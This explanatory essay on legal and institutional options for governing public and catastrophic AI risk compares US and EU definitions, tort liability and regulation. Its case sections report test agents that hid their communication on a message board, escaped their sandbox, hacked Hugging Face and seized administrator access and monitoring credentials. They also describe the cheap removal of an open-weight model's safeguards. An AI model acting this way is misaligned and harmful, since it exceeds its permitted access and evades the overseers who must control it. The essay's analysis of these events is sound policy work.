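# Institutional options for governing catastrophic and public risks from artificial intelligence

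## What public risk and catastrophic risk mean

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) comprises the laws, public bodies and private arrangements through which societies try to prevent AI systems from doing harm, or to make someone pay when they do. AI has no agreed definition. After considering several, Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, settled for one he called "blissfully circular": machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. Recent laws and bills on large-scale harm concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train these models, and very large numbers of people use them through chatbots and other firms' software.

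People who want to govern AI models tend to worry that a few firms produce dangers everybody else has to bear, and that some of those dangers are enormous. Legal scholars call the first kind of danger public risk and the second catastrophic risk. The two overlap and are easy to confuse, but a law drafted for one can fail to cover the other at all.

### Public risk

Peter Huber, an American lawyer, coined the term "public risk" in "Safety and the Second Best", a 1985 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. He meant threats to health or safety that come from central or mass production, reach a great many people, and lie "largely outside the individual risk bearer's direct understanding and control". In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, a symposium paper from the same year, he gave the examples of big power stations, jumbo jets, mass-produced vaccines, food additives, hazardous waste and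 recombinant DNA. He added that the harm often lies far in the future. Private risks, by contrast, come from nature, or from things made in small units, with local effects that those exposed can more or less control. His standard examples were wood stoves and cars.

Huber also thought that public risks generally have what he called a "zero-infinity" character. Either almost everyone is exposed and each person's chance of harm is minuscule, as with pollution, or exposure is unlikely but would hurt a great many people at once, as with a nuclear accident. The usual technical measure of risk, which Gillette and Krier (1990) use in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do, so it does not capture this difference. If a pollutant gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, the expected toll is 300. The expected toll is also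 300 if a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 300,000. Yet the pollutant will kill roughly 300 people, scattered and hard to trace, while the plant will almost certainly kill nobody but could kill 300,000 people at once.

The distinction between public and private risk is not sharp, as Huber himself conceded. Gillette and Krier give the example of thousands of wood stoves, each a private risk, whose combined smoke pollutes everybody's air. A public risk is also not necessarily a greater one. Huber argued more broadly that new, centralised technologies are often safer than what they replace. For example, commercial flight kills fewer people than the same journeys by car, and vaccination kills fewer than the disease. Gillette and Krier doubted the conclusions he drew about institutions, but the term "public risk" still describes who creates a risk and who bears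 it, regardless of its size.

Scherer applied the term to AI. He noted that earlier writers on public risk had in mind nuclear power, environmental threats and mass-produced goods, and he thought AI was almost certain to generate many public risks too. A frontier model fits the definition quite well. One company trains it, and every user gets the same flaws. Users cannot inspect it, and even outside experts may fail to detect a harmful feature. The control part of the definition is harder to apply, because people choose to consult a chatbot, as they choose to light a stove, but a bystander harmed by a chatbot's user has made no such choice.

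Scherer thought the new element was that the producer might also lose control. He distinguished a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, in which no human can. He added that even a loss of general control need not endanger the public much if the system's objectives match the public's, though he doubted that anyone could easily ensure this. His examples of working AI were chess programs and driverless cars, so this part of the article was a forecast about more versatile systems.

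### Catastrophic risk

The federal judge Richard Posner wrote an early book-length legal treatment of catastrophic risk, *Catastrophe* (2004). He defined a catastrophe as "a momentous tragic usually sudden event" that produces "utter overthrow or ruin" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). His examples included asteroid strikes, engineered pandemics, runaway physics experiments and robots out of control. Posner (2008) described a catastrophe as a disaster whose probability is very low or unknown but which would cause enormous losses. He used the 2005 New Orleans flood to show how large a loss can be even when the death toll is small. The flood killed about one 250th as many people as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

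Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, and for many catastrophes the probability is unknown. Posner dealt with this by assuming some numbers. If the extinction of humanity would cost $600 trillion, and a particle accelerator had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing it, the expected loss would be $60 million a year. The reviewer called this "sheer postulation", with some justification, since assuming a chance of one in 100,000 would raise the expected loss to $6 billion a year. The calculation shows that a tiny probability can matter when the potential loss is large enough, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend.

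Posner defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, while Huber defines public risk by where the harm comes from and who bears it. An asteroid could kill everyone, and nobody could escape it by being careful, but it is a private risk in Huber's scheme because it comes from nature.

### The threshold in American legislation

Legislators in the United States have used numbers in their definitions, where Posner used the word "enormous". The full wording is in the 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced for federal oversight of frontier models. The state measures closely resemble it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the definitions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (which still awaited the governor's signature when the Forum wrote)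 largely matched those in an earlier federal draft.

Under the House bill, a catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material risk". A risk can qualify before anyone has died, as long as the harm is foreseeable and the risk is more than trivial, though the definition sets no minimum probability. The risk must arise from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. An unreleased model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, for instance because the developer uses it in-house or because thieves might steal it from storage. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later rounds of training. A model trained with less computation would fall outside the definition even if it did the same damage.

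The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. The definition can therefore cover a developer's model even when a terrorist contributes more to the harm.

The statutory threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. These thresholds are low compared with Posner's examples. The tsunami killed about a quarter of a million people, and the New Orleans flood killed roughly a thousand, twenty times the statutory number. The crash of one mid-sized airliner can kill more than 50.

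The harm must also arise from a "single incident". The Forum found this condition in all three state measures but not in the earlier federal draft. The July bill includes it. Section 2, the bill's definitions section, does not define "incident" as a standalone term, so which harms qualify may depend heavily on how the word is interpreted.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

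- giving help that is not publicly available in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Even then, the exclusions include information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models to which frontier models belong), lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

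The definition's list of causes probably narrows it more than the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion do. For example, a frontier model under human supervision could crash a power grid by mistake and kill hundreds of people, and the definition would not count this as a catastrophic risk.

### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a different term, "systemic risk", and defines it more widely. The term covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those effects must also be able to spread at scale along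 the value chain, through the businesses that build on the model to their customers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

This definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of monetary damage, does not require a single incident, and does not limit the causes to a closed list. It also covers damage to rights, which the American definition does not. This breadth makes it vague. A developer can at least try to estimate whether an accident might injure 51 people, but two honest assessors could disagree indefinitely about whether a model has foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole".

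### Three test cases

Suppose a frontier model gives bad medical advice, and 60 people who follow it die, each at home, over the course of a year. This is a public risk in nearly every respect, because one product exposed many users to an error they were in no position to spot, but it is nothing like a catastrophe in Posner's sense. It would not qualify under the House bill either, because bad advice is not on the bill's list of causes. The number of dead is high enough, but the bill requires a "single incident" and there seem to be 60. A lawyer could argue that the release of the faulty model was the single incident, since the bill leaves "incident" undefined. European law comes closer to covering the case, since public health is at stake and the error spreads at scale. But it requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a mediocre model can give bad medical advice too.

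Huber's question of what the advice replaced also matters here. If the same model steered several hundred other people to a doctor in time, its users may be safer overall than before. That would not comfort the 60 families or excuse an error the developer could have fixed.

Suppose that someone uses a frontier model to engineer a pathogen and releases it, killing thousands. The definitions agree on this case. The victims had no say in what was coming and no understanding of it. The loss is sudden and enormous, and engineered disease was one of Posner's own examples. A court could treat the release as a single incident, biological weapons come first in the list of causes, and the European definition includes both public health and security. The only real ground for dispute is the exclusion for public information. Under the House bill, regardless of the number of deaths, the developer's model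 did not create a catastrophic risk if it only repeated what a determined reader could have found in journals.

The third case involves no single event. Companies, armies and ministries hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible local reason, until people can no longer take the decisions back. This would be a loss of human control on the largest possible scale, yet none of the definitions fits it well. Huber's is awkward because the risk is the sum of thousands of separate choices, like the smoke from the stoves, rather than the product of a central source. Scherer's terms also fit poorly, since each system may go on obeying its owner. Posner's phrase "usually sudden" allows for gradual catastrophes, but he was more interested in sudden ones. The announcement of a talk he gave, Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005),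 specifies abrupt global warming "as distinct from gradual".

The gradual case meets almost none of the House bill's criteria. It involves no single incident and perhaps no death or damage that anyone could count. "Evading control" suggests a model that escapes people's control, whereas in the gradual case people give up control themselves. The bill separately lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no minimum harm, but this also means a particular model escaping the control of particular people. Only the European phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover the gradual case, but it also covers a great deal else.

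### The legal terms

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for compensation. Most tort claims over accidents rest on negligence, under which the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. For example, if a company's model empties a stranger's bank account even though the company tested the model as thoroughly as anyone could expect, the stranger can recover the money from the company under strict liability but not in negligence.

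Economists would call the stranger's loss an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the dealings that produced it. The company has too little reason to prevent the loss because it shares the gains from the model with its customers while the stranger bears part of the cost. Liability shifts that cost back to the company by requiring it to compensate the stranger.

It does so *ex post*, after the harm, whereas rules, tests and permits work *ex ante*, before it. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because a company that expects to be sued may take care in advance. But a court normally needs an injury before it can award anything, and the traditional rules, which Huber described with some nostalgia, were strict about this. The plaintiff had to show a special injury, not one that the whole community shared, and that this defendant more likely than not caused it. A 1 per cent chance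 that a factory caused a cancer was not enough. The plaintiff also had to wait until the harm was at least imminent. In *Fletcher v. Bealey*, an English case of 1885, the owner of a paper mill asked the court to stop a chemical manufacturer upstream from piling waste at the river's edge. Nobody disputed that the waste would do damage if it reached the water, but the court refused because the damage was not demonstrably imminent.

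By 1985 American courts had loosened all of these rules, and Huber, who wanted agencies to manage public risks, thought the courts had gone much too far. Still, the old rules show which harms lawsuits were designed to handle. The families in the medical case have an identifiable defendant, separate injuries and perhaps a record of the conversation, so ordinary tort law may serve them better than any statute on catastrophe. In the gradual loss of control, a court would have no such defendant, injuries or record on which to base a ruling.

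### Whether "risk" is the right word

All the definitions so far treat the harms of AI as risks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski objects that this is a choice with consequences. She compares American and European AI laws and proposals with risk regulation in older fields such as the environment and health, and claims that risk regulation comes with "policy baggage".

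The most serious problem with risk regulation is that it assumes people will use the technology. A regulator who asks how to reduce a system's risks has already partly accepted that the system should exist. The law then tends to rely on assessments, audits and adjustments, and seldom addresses whether some uses should be ruled out altogether. Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Risk regulation also works best on harms that can be counted, and tends to overlook other harms and the people who suffer them, who are often already marginalized. It can also present political decisions as technical ones. And it usually doesn't compensate injured people, whereas a successful lawsuit does.

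The American threshold supports her point about measurement. It is defined by quantities, fifty people and $1 billion, and so leaves out the slow surrender of human judgement, which is not a quantity. The House bill also supports her point about repair. It describes mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Under this balancing test, a large enough promised benefit can justify a large risk. Someone has to estimate, or at least judge, both the benefits and the risk, and for the unknown probabilities that Posner described, those estimates will be guesses even if they look like engineering.

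The usual reply is that lawsuits come too late. In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a summary of her argument in Lawfare, Kaminski grants that AI harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, that plaintiffs have trouble proving causation, and that some of the harm may still lie in the future, all of which make lawsuits a poor fit. The reply is stronger for catastrophic risk. After a pandemic, compensation would not bring back the dead, and the defendant might have no money or no longer exist. Scherer also thought that *ex post* measures might be ineffective, particularly against catastrophic risks.

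This seems right as an answer to anyone who would rely on lawsuits alone, but it does not answer Kaminski's objection. She wants regulators to use a larger set of tools, including outright bans, and a ban also acts before the harm, so the lateness of liability is no argument against one. The language of risk does not strictly rule out a ban either. The House bill would have large developers describe how they review their own risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, or to use it internally at all. A company could decide against release or use after such a review, but it would give up the revenue.

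## Why these risks are hard to regulate

Banning a model, licensing it or suing over it requires knowing what the law counts as AI, who is building it, what it might do and, after an accident, who was responsible. Scherer argued in 2016 that AI would make these things unusually hard to know. Before any harm, development might need little visible infrastructure (discreet), involve people in many places (diffuse), combine parts that strangers made separately (discrete) and be hard for outsiders to inspect (opaque). After the harm, a court might decide that nobody could have foreseen it, and people might have lost control of the system. Ten years later, some of these difficulties have shrunk, at least for frontier models, while others look worse than he described.

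### Defining AI in law

Scherer thought AI was hard to define because of the word "intelligence". People understand intelligence by comparison with themselves, so what counts as intelligence changes whenever machines improve. John McCarthy, the computer scientist usually credited with coining the term AI, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Chess, for example, was one test of intelligence until a computer beat the world's best player in 1997, and then observers tended to decide that it had never been a good test.

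Textbooks often define AI by its goals or by rational action, but Scherer doubted that either definition would work in a statute. If a goal is any end that someone can state precisely, a stamping machine has a goal and would count as AI. If AI means software that acts rationally, the law would cover video game opponents but miss programs that act irrationally, which could be more dangerous because they are harder to predict.

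The United States Code defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" (quoted in Arbel, Tokson and Lin, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). A spam filter seems to meet this definition as easily as a frontier model does, but a rule strict enough for the most dangerous system would be far too strict for a spam filter. In *Regulating Machine Learning*, the legal scholar Coglianese (2023) argues that this variety among systems matters more to a regulator than the autonomy or opacity of the algorithms.

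Recent proposals avoid much of the problem of defining AI by leaving most AI out. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposes special rules only for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The computation thresholds in the House bill and the EU's AI Act also leave out most systems, and regulators can at least measure computation. Scherer wrote that any definition would cover too much or too little, but he did not think this was fatal, because the law often has to give precise definitions to imprecise terms.

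### Finding the developer

Regulators had little difficulty establishing what Scherer called the "who" and the "where" of twentieth-century public risks, because facilities such as nuclear plants and chemical works cost a great deal to build and needed their staff on site. He feared that AI would be different, because anyone with a computer and an internet connection could work on it from a garage or a dorm room. One of his examples was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning software that people could edit online. On a single day in April 2015, users in at least four countries made nineteen changes to it, and some of the users gave no location.

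This fear has largely not come true for frontier models, because training one takes so much computation. The typical 2012 laptop that Scherer mentions could do 50 billion operations a second, so it would need about 63 million years to reach the House bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 would need more than 90 years. Finishing in months requires a very large data centre full of specialised chips, which few companies can afford.

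Scherer noted that large companies were already moving into the field, as when Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind for $500 million in 2014. He added that if computing power proved crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years.

He also warned that firms could escape intrusive rules by moving their work abroad, since AI development needed so little equipment. That threat is weaker now because a data centre is harder to move than a team of programmers, but a company can still build its next one in another country. A regulator may also know where a data centre is without knowing much about what happens inside it.

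### Case A: the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model set up to carry out a long task on a computer with little supervision.) OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The main model involved was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

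OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal company service, which the agents then used as a message board, and that on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the message board, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

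In early July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The people leading the response did not know the board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was, although some of their colleagues had seen it more than a month earlier.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and extended their access the next day. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), draws on a talk by OpenAI and reflects slightly worse on the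 company. In his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials after its internal investigation, and learned that it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

The damage seems to have been small. According to Hugging Face's findings, reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets with apparent links to such tests. But for more than a week OpenAI, the only company that could switch the agents off, did not know it needed to. Hugging Face could defend its own servers but had no power over OpenAI's.

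Public authorities acted afterwards. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued in November. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI says it was for internal use only. If so, a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it.

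### Opacity and separately made parts

Scherer used "opacity" mostly to mean secrecy. Mechanics and parts makers understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together, but a software company can keep its code to itself. Arbel and colleagues describe a deeper kind of opacity. A trained model consists of vast tables of numbers that even its developer can't interpret. A law forcing companies to publish their code, one of the remedies Scherer considered, would reduce the secrecy but wouldn't make the numbers any easier to interpret.

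The July incident was mainly a case of secrecy and of poor communication within one company. The agents wrote out much of their reasoning, and investigators could read it later. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky". But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company has since used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring software, which may now catch behaviour it would have missed in June.

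Outsiders depend on what the company lets them see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June and nearly all of the following week, when the agents were moving through OpenAI's own network.

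California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. Not all of these were necessarily successful attacks. The complaint also describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and dealt constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested the allegations, but it is striking that a state government with subpoena powers says it can't find out what happened at one well-known company in its own territory.

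The discreteness of AI, meaning that different people make its parts at different times, also played a role. The agents exploited flaws in another company's service and in Hugging Face's software, and used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Scherer worried that having so many contributors would make it hard to say who was most responsible, particularly when someone had written a component years earlier without AI in mind. He answered that courts have long divided liability among the makers of car parts. That approach seems adequate for harm of this size. A regulator acting before the harm has an easier job, because one company trains the frontier model and decides how to test it, whoever wrote the rest of the software.

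### Foreseeing what a model will do

In negligence law, a defendant is usually liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. Scherer thought AI would strain this rule, and one of his examples was C-Path, a program that studied images of breast tumours. It found that the tissue around the cancer cells predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cells themselves, which contradicted medical opinion at the time. He attributed this less to creativity than to a computer's ability to examine many more possibilities than a person can, without a person's assumptions about which ones are worth examining.

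Developers want AI systems to find answers people don't expect, since a system that finds only expected ones is worth less. A developer may therefore intend its system to behave unexpectedly without intending any particular thing it does. Scherer feared that courts would treat what a system learned after it left the developer as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that frees the original wrongdoer from liability. Victims might then have nobody to sue.

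Anderljung and colleagues described a related obstacle to regulating AI before it causes harm, which they called the unexpected capabilities problem. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably during training and remain undetected until after release, when users find new ways of working with the model. Arbel and colleagues give a harmless example, in which OpenAI trained ChatGPT as a language model and people later found that it could play chess well. Testers can look only for abilities they have thought of, so a test that finds no dangerous abilities is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

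How far Case A supports this depends on how specifically the event is described. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face on 11 July. But the company had trained models that were good at attacking software and was running them with reduced safeguards, and its staff had seen them bypass their restrictions in May. California alleges on roughly these grounds that the attack was foreseeable.

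OpenAI later found further signs. During one training run, the agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident.

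A court can make almost any accident foreseeable by describing it broadly, or unforeseeable by describing it in detail. Judges faced this choice long before AI, and Scherer pointed out that courts have always adjusted their rules on causation as technology changed. A court can reasonably expect a developer to foresee that an agent trained to attack might attack the wrong target.

The unexpected capabilities problem is harder to address this way, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a model does not yet have an accident to describe.

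### Case B: a pathogen made with an open-weight model

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download, run and change these "open-weight" models. Training a frontier model can no longer be done discreetly or by scattered groups of people, but using and altering an open-weight model can. A model that only a few companies could create can spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation, which Anderljung and colleagues called the proliferation problem. Arbel and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, a Meta model of about 140 gigabytes, which takes a little over an hour to download on a home connection.

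Arbel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on training the original. The experiment shows how cheaply someone could remove the safeguards, though not that the advice would have worked. Arbel and colleagues accept that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

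Suppose a developer carefully tests a model much more capable than today's, then publishes its weights. A year later, a stranger removes the safeguards on a private computer, uses the model to help make a pathogen, and releases it, killing thousands of people. Before publication, a regulator could have dealt with one company that held every copy. Afterwards, the developer cannot recall the model, and nobody else can notice the stranger's changes. The stranger almost certainly can't compensate the victims, and the developer will say that someone else altered its product and committed the crime.

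Open weights also help defenders. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said that his company tried to analyse the July attack with closed models, but their safety restrictions got in the way. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company turned to an open model that it could adapt and run on its own computers. Losing this help is a drawback of restricting open weights, though it may matter less in biology. A company can often repair vulnerable software within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

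### Case C: loss of control inside a laboratory

Scherer thought people could lose control of a system through a malfunction, a security breach, flawed programming or the speed of computers. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another disrupted the stock market very quickly. Flawed programming worried him most. A system can do harm without malice if its objective differs from what its programmers meant. In an example he borrowed from a standard AI textbook, a system told to minimise human suffering ends the human race, because people will suffer as long as they exist.

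Anderljung and colleagues used the term "deployment safety problem" for the difficulty of keeping a model safe in use. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, users find ways round the refusals, and the developer has to respond again. But a model can also do harm before deployment. In its July tests, OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could do and what protection they would need. Such tests make a release safer and produce information that regulators also want, but they can themselves be dangerous.

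From 13 to 19 July, the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers, on OpenAI's own network. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI was evidently still able to stop the tests, which it began doing on 19 July, so the July incident looks more like a failure to notice than what Scherer called a loss of local control. According to IBTimes UK, California also alleges that an agent escaped its restrictions during a training run on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two hours before intervening.

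Now suppose that a company is training a model that no customer has ever used. Its agents gain control of the computers they run on and of the software that monitors them. Staff order a shutdown, and nothing happens. Nobody outside the company has suffered any harm yet, so there is no plaintiff, and a law that applies on release has not come into play. The only people who know are employees, whose employer has strong commercial reasons to keep the matter quiet. (California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety, NPR reports.)

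Scherer wrote that the problem of control makes it harder to limit harm once a system exists, but no harder to regulate its development beforehand. This is true of a regulator's legal powers but less true of its knowledge, because in Case C the regulator must act before or during training, when even the developer is unsure what the model will be able to do.

### Rare and extreme events

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt argued that AI companies have little incentive to guard against "black swans", rare events with extreme consequences, because the companies do not bear the losses that fall on society at large. He also argued that the main regulatory proposals of the time concentrated on immediate harms. That second criticism is weaker now, because the final AI Act has rules on systemic risk, and the American state laws and House bill address catastrophic risk by name.

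Regulators still have very little experience to learn from. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 100 each year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly risk is one in 1,000, that figure rises to about 99 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it gives a regulator almost no help in deciding which estimate is right, even though one risk is ten times the other. Road safety officials can judge whether a rule is working because enough people crash every year.

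One partial remedy is to study near misses, incidents that did little harm but had the same cause as a possible catastrophe. OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot", and Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests. These incidents are good evidence that agents can escape their restrictions and that developers can fail to notice, but much weaker evidence about the chance of mass deaths. The agents in Case A were apparently looking for test answers, and nobody knows how often a similar escape would end in an attack on a hospital or a power grid. California's figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control.

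### Regulating the technology or its uses

Governments have usually regulated software by what people use it for, such as driving a car or approving a loan. Arbel and colleagues argue that this is no longer enough, and that the law should also cover AI as a technology, including its research and development, an approach they call systemic regulation. They point to several features that make AI unpredictable: models acquire abilities that nobody designed, developers can't fully explain how models work, the systems are easy to copy, and they increasingly act by themselves. If a danger comes from the model, it will turn up in many uses at once, including uses that no regulator has thought of. Because the benefits and harms of AI are uncertain and the worst outcomes could be so bad, they favour precaution.

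One objection to regulating AI as a single technology draws on Coglianese's point about variety. People apply machine learning to thousands of unrelated tasks, and a regulator of cars or medicines may understand the danger in its own field much better than a general AI regulator would. Regulating the technology as a whole could also delay useful products because of dangers they do not pose.

This reply is strong against rules for all AI but weaker against rules for frontier models, where a single product has many different uses. The three cases also support Arbel and colleagues. In Case B the use was already a crime, and another rule against it would hardly deter someone willing to start an epidemic. In Cases A and C the model had no customers or commercial use, so a regulator responsible only for particular uses would have had nothing to regulate.

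## How to choose between courts and regulators

If frontier models need their own rules, the next question is who should apply them. Courts can make a developer pay after an accident, while regulators can order precautions before one. Lawyers and economists have debated this choice for decades, mostly over pollution, drugs and nuclear power, and much of what they said also applies to AI.

### Shavell's four tests

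In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that help decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. They are whether the injurer or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. The law leaves most ordinary accidents to lawsuits and directly regulates many serious hazards to health and the environment, and Shavell thought this division broadly made sense given these factors.

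Liability usually has the advantage on knowledge, because the people who run an activity tend to know its dangers, and the cost of preventing them, better than officials do. If they expect to pay for the harm, they can use that knowledge to choose sensible precautions, whereas an official who knows less may order the wrong ones. Frontier developers clearly know more than governments about their own models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had its agents' written reasoning on its own computers, while California says it couldn't get a full account even with subpoenas.

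But liability uses only the knowledge that a developer has or thinks worth acquiring, and a model's new abilities can emerge without warning, as Kolt (2024) points out. Gillette and Krier argue that firms also often lack good information about risks because nothing prompts them to look for it. A government may know things that a developer doesn't, such as secret intelligence about weapons programmes, or what went wrong at rival companies if they all have to report their accidents. The knowledge test therefore favours liability for ordinary harms but doesn't clearly favour either liability or regulation for catastrophic ones.

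### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Because it can't lose more than it has, it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a firm worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million precaution would halve that chance, saving society an expected $50 million, well above its cost. But the firm can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected liability is $5 million. The firm declines the precaution because it would reduce that liability by only $2.5 million.

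In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm is worth at least $40 billion. The largest AI developers are worth much more than that, so suppose the firm is worth $1 trillion. It could then pay the whole $100 billion, and halving the chance of disaster would save it the full $50 million, so it would buy the precaution. In theory, a valuation near $1 trillion solves the problem for a disaster of this size.

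It doesn't solve the problem for larger disasters. If the harm would be $10 trillion, halving the chance is worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to a firm with $1 trillion to lose. The firm would still buy the $20 million precaution, but it would turn down an equally effective one that cost $1 billion, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost.

A valuation is also a poor guide to what victims could collect. It reflects what investors would pay for a share in future profits, and few would pay as much for a company that had just killed thousands of people. The owners would lose their money, which may deter them, but the victims would not receive it. A rich company can put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. Smaller companies can also modify and release models, and so can the stranger in Case B, who has almost nothing a court could take.

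Even if the owners stand to lose a lot, the managers may not share their concern. Gillette and Krier compare one venture that is almost certain to add $1 million to profits with another that removes a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million loss. The two are worth about the same, but a manager can point to the extra profit and can't easily prove that she prevented a disaster. Distant losses also look small on a balance sheet. Gillette and Krier calculate that, at an interest rate of 10 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million in twenty years is equivalent to losing only $150,000 today.

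Some scholars propose punitive damages for smaller accidents when a firm couldn't pay for a large one. Without a remedy like this, the ability-to-pay test favours regulating catastrophic risks. Gillette and Krier, who are generally sceptical of agencies, concede that regulation might work better than lawsuits when injurers can't pay.

### Lawsuits that never happen, and the cost of each system

A firm that could pay damages will still discount them if it thinks victims may not sue or may fail to prove their case. The $1 trillion firm in the first example buys the $20 million precaution because this saves it $50 million in expected liability. If it expects to escape liability for 60 per cent of such disasters, the saving falls to $20 million. If it expects to escape more often than that, the precaution costs more than it saves.

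An AI developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. When a chatbot gives deadly medical advice, there may be a record of the conversation, and the families may know whose chatbot it was. The victims of an engineered pathogen may never learn that its maker used an AI model, let alone which one. Identifying the developer can also take time. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own agents. In a gradual loss of control, there may be nobody in particular to sue. This test therefore favours regulation in most catastrophic cases and liability in many everyday ones.

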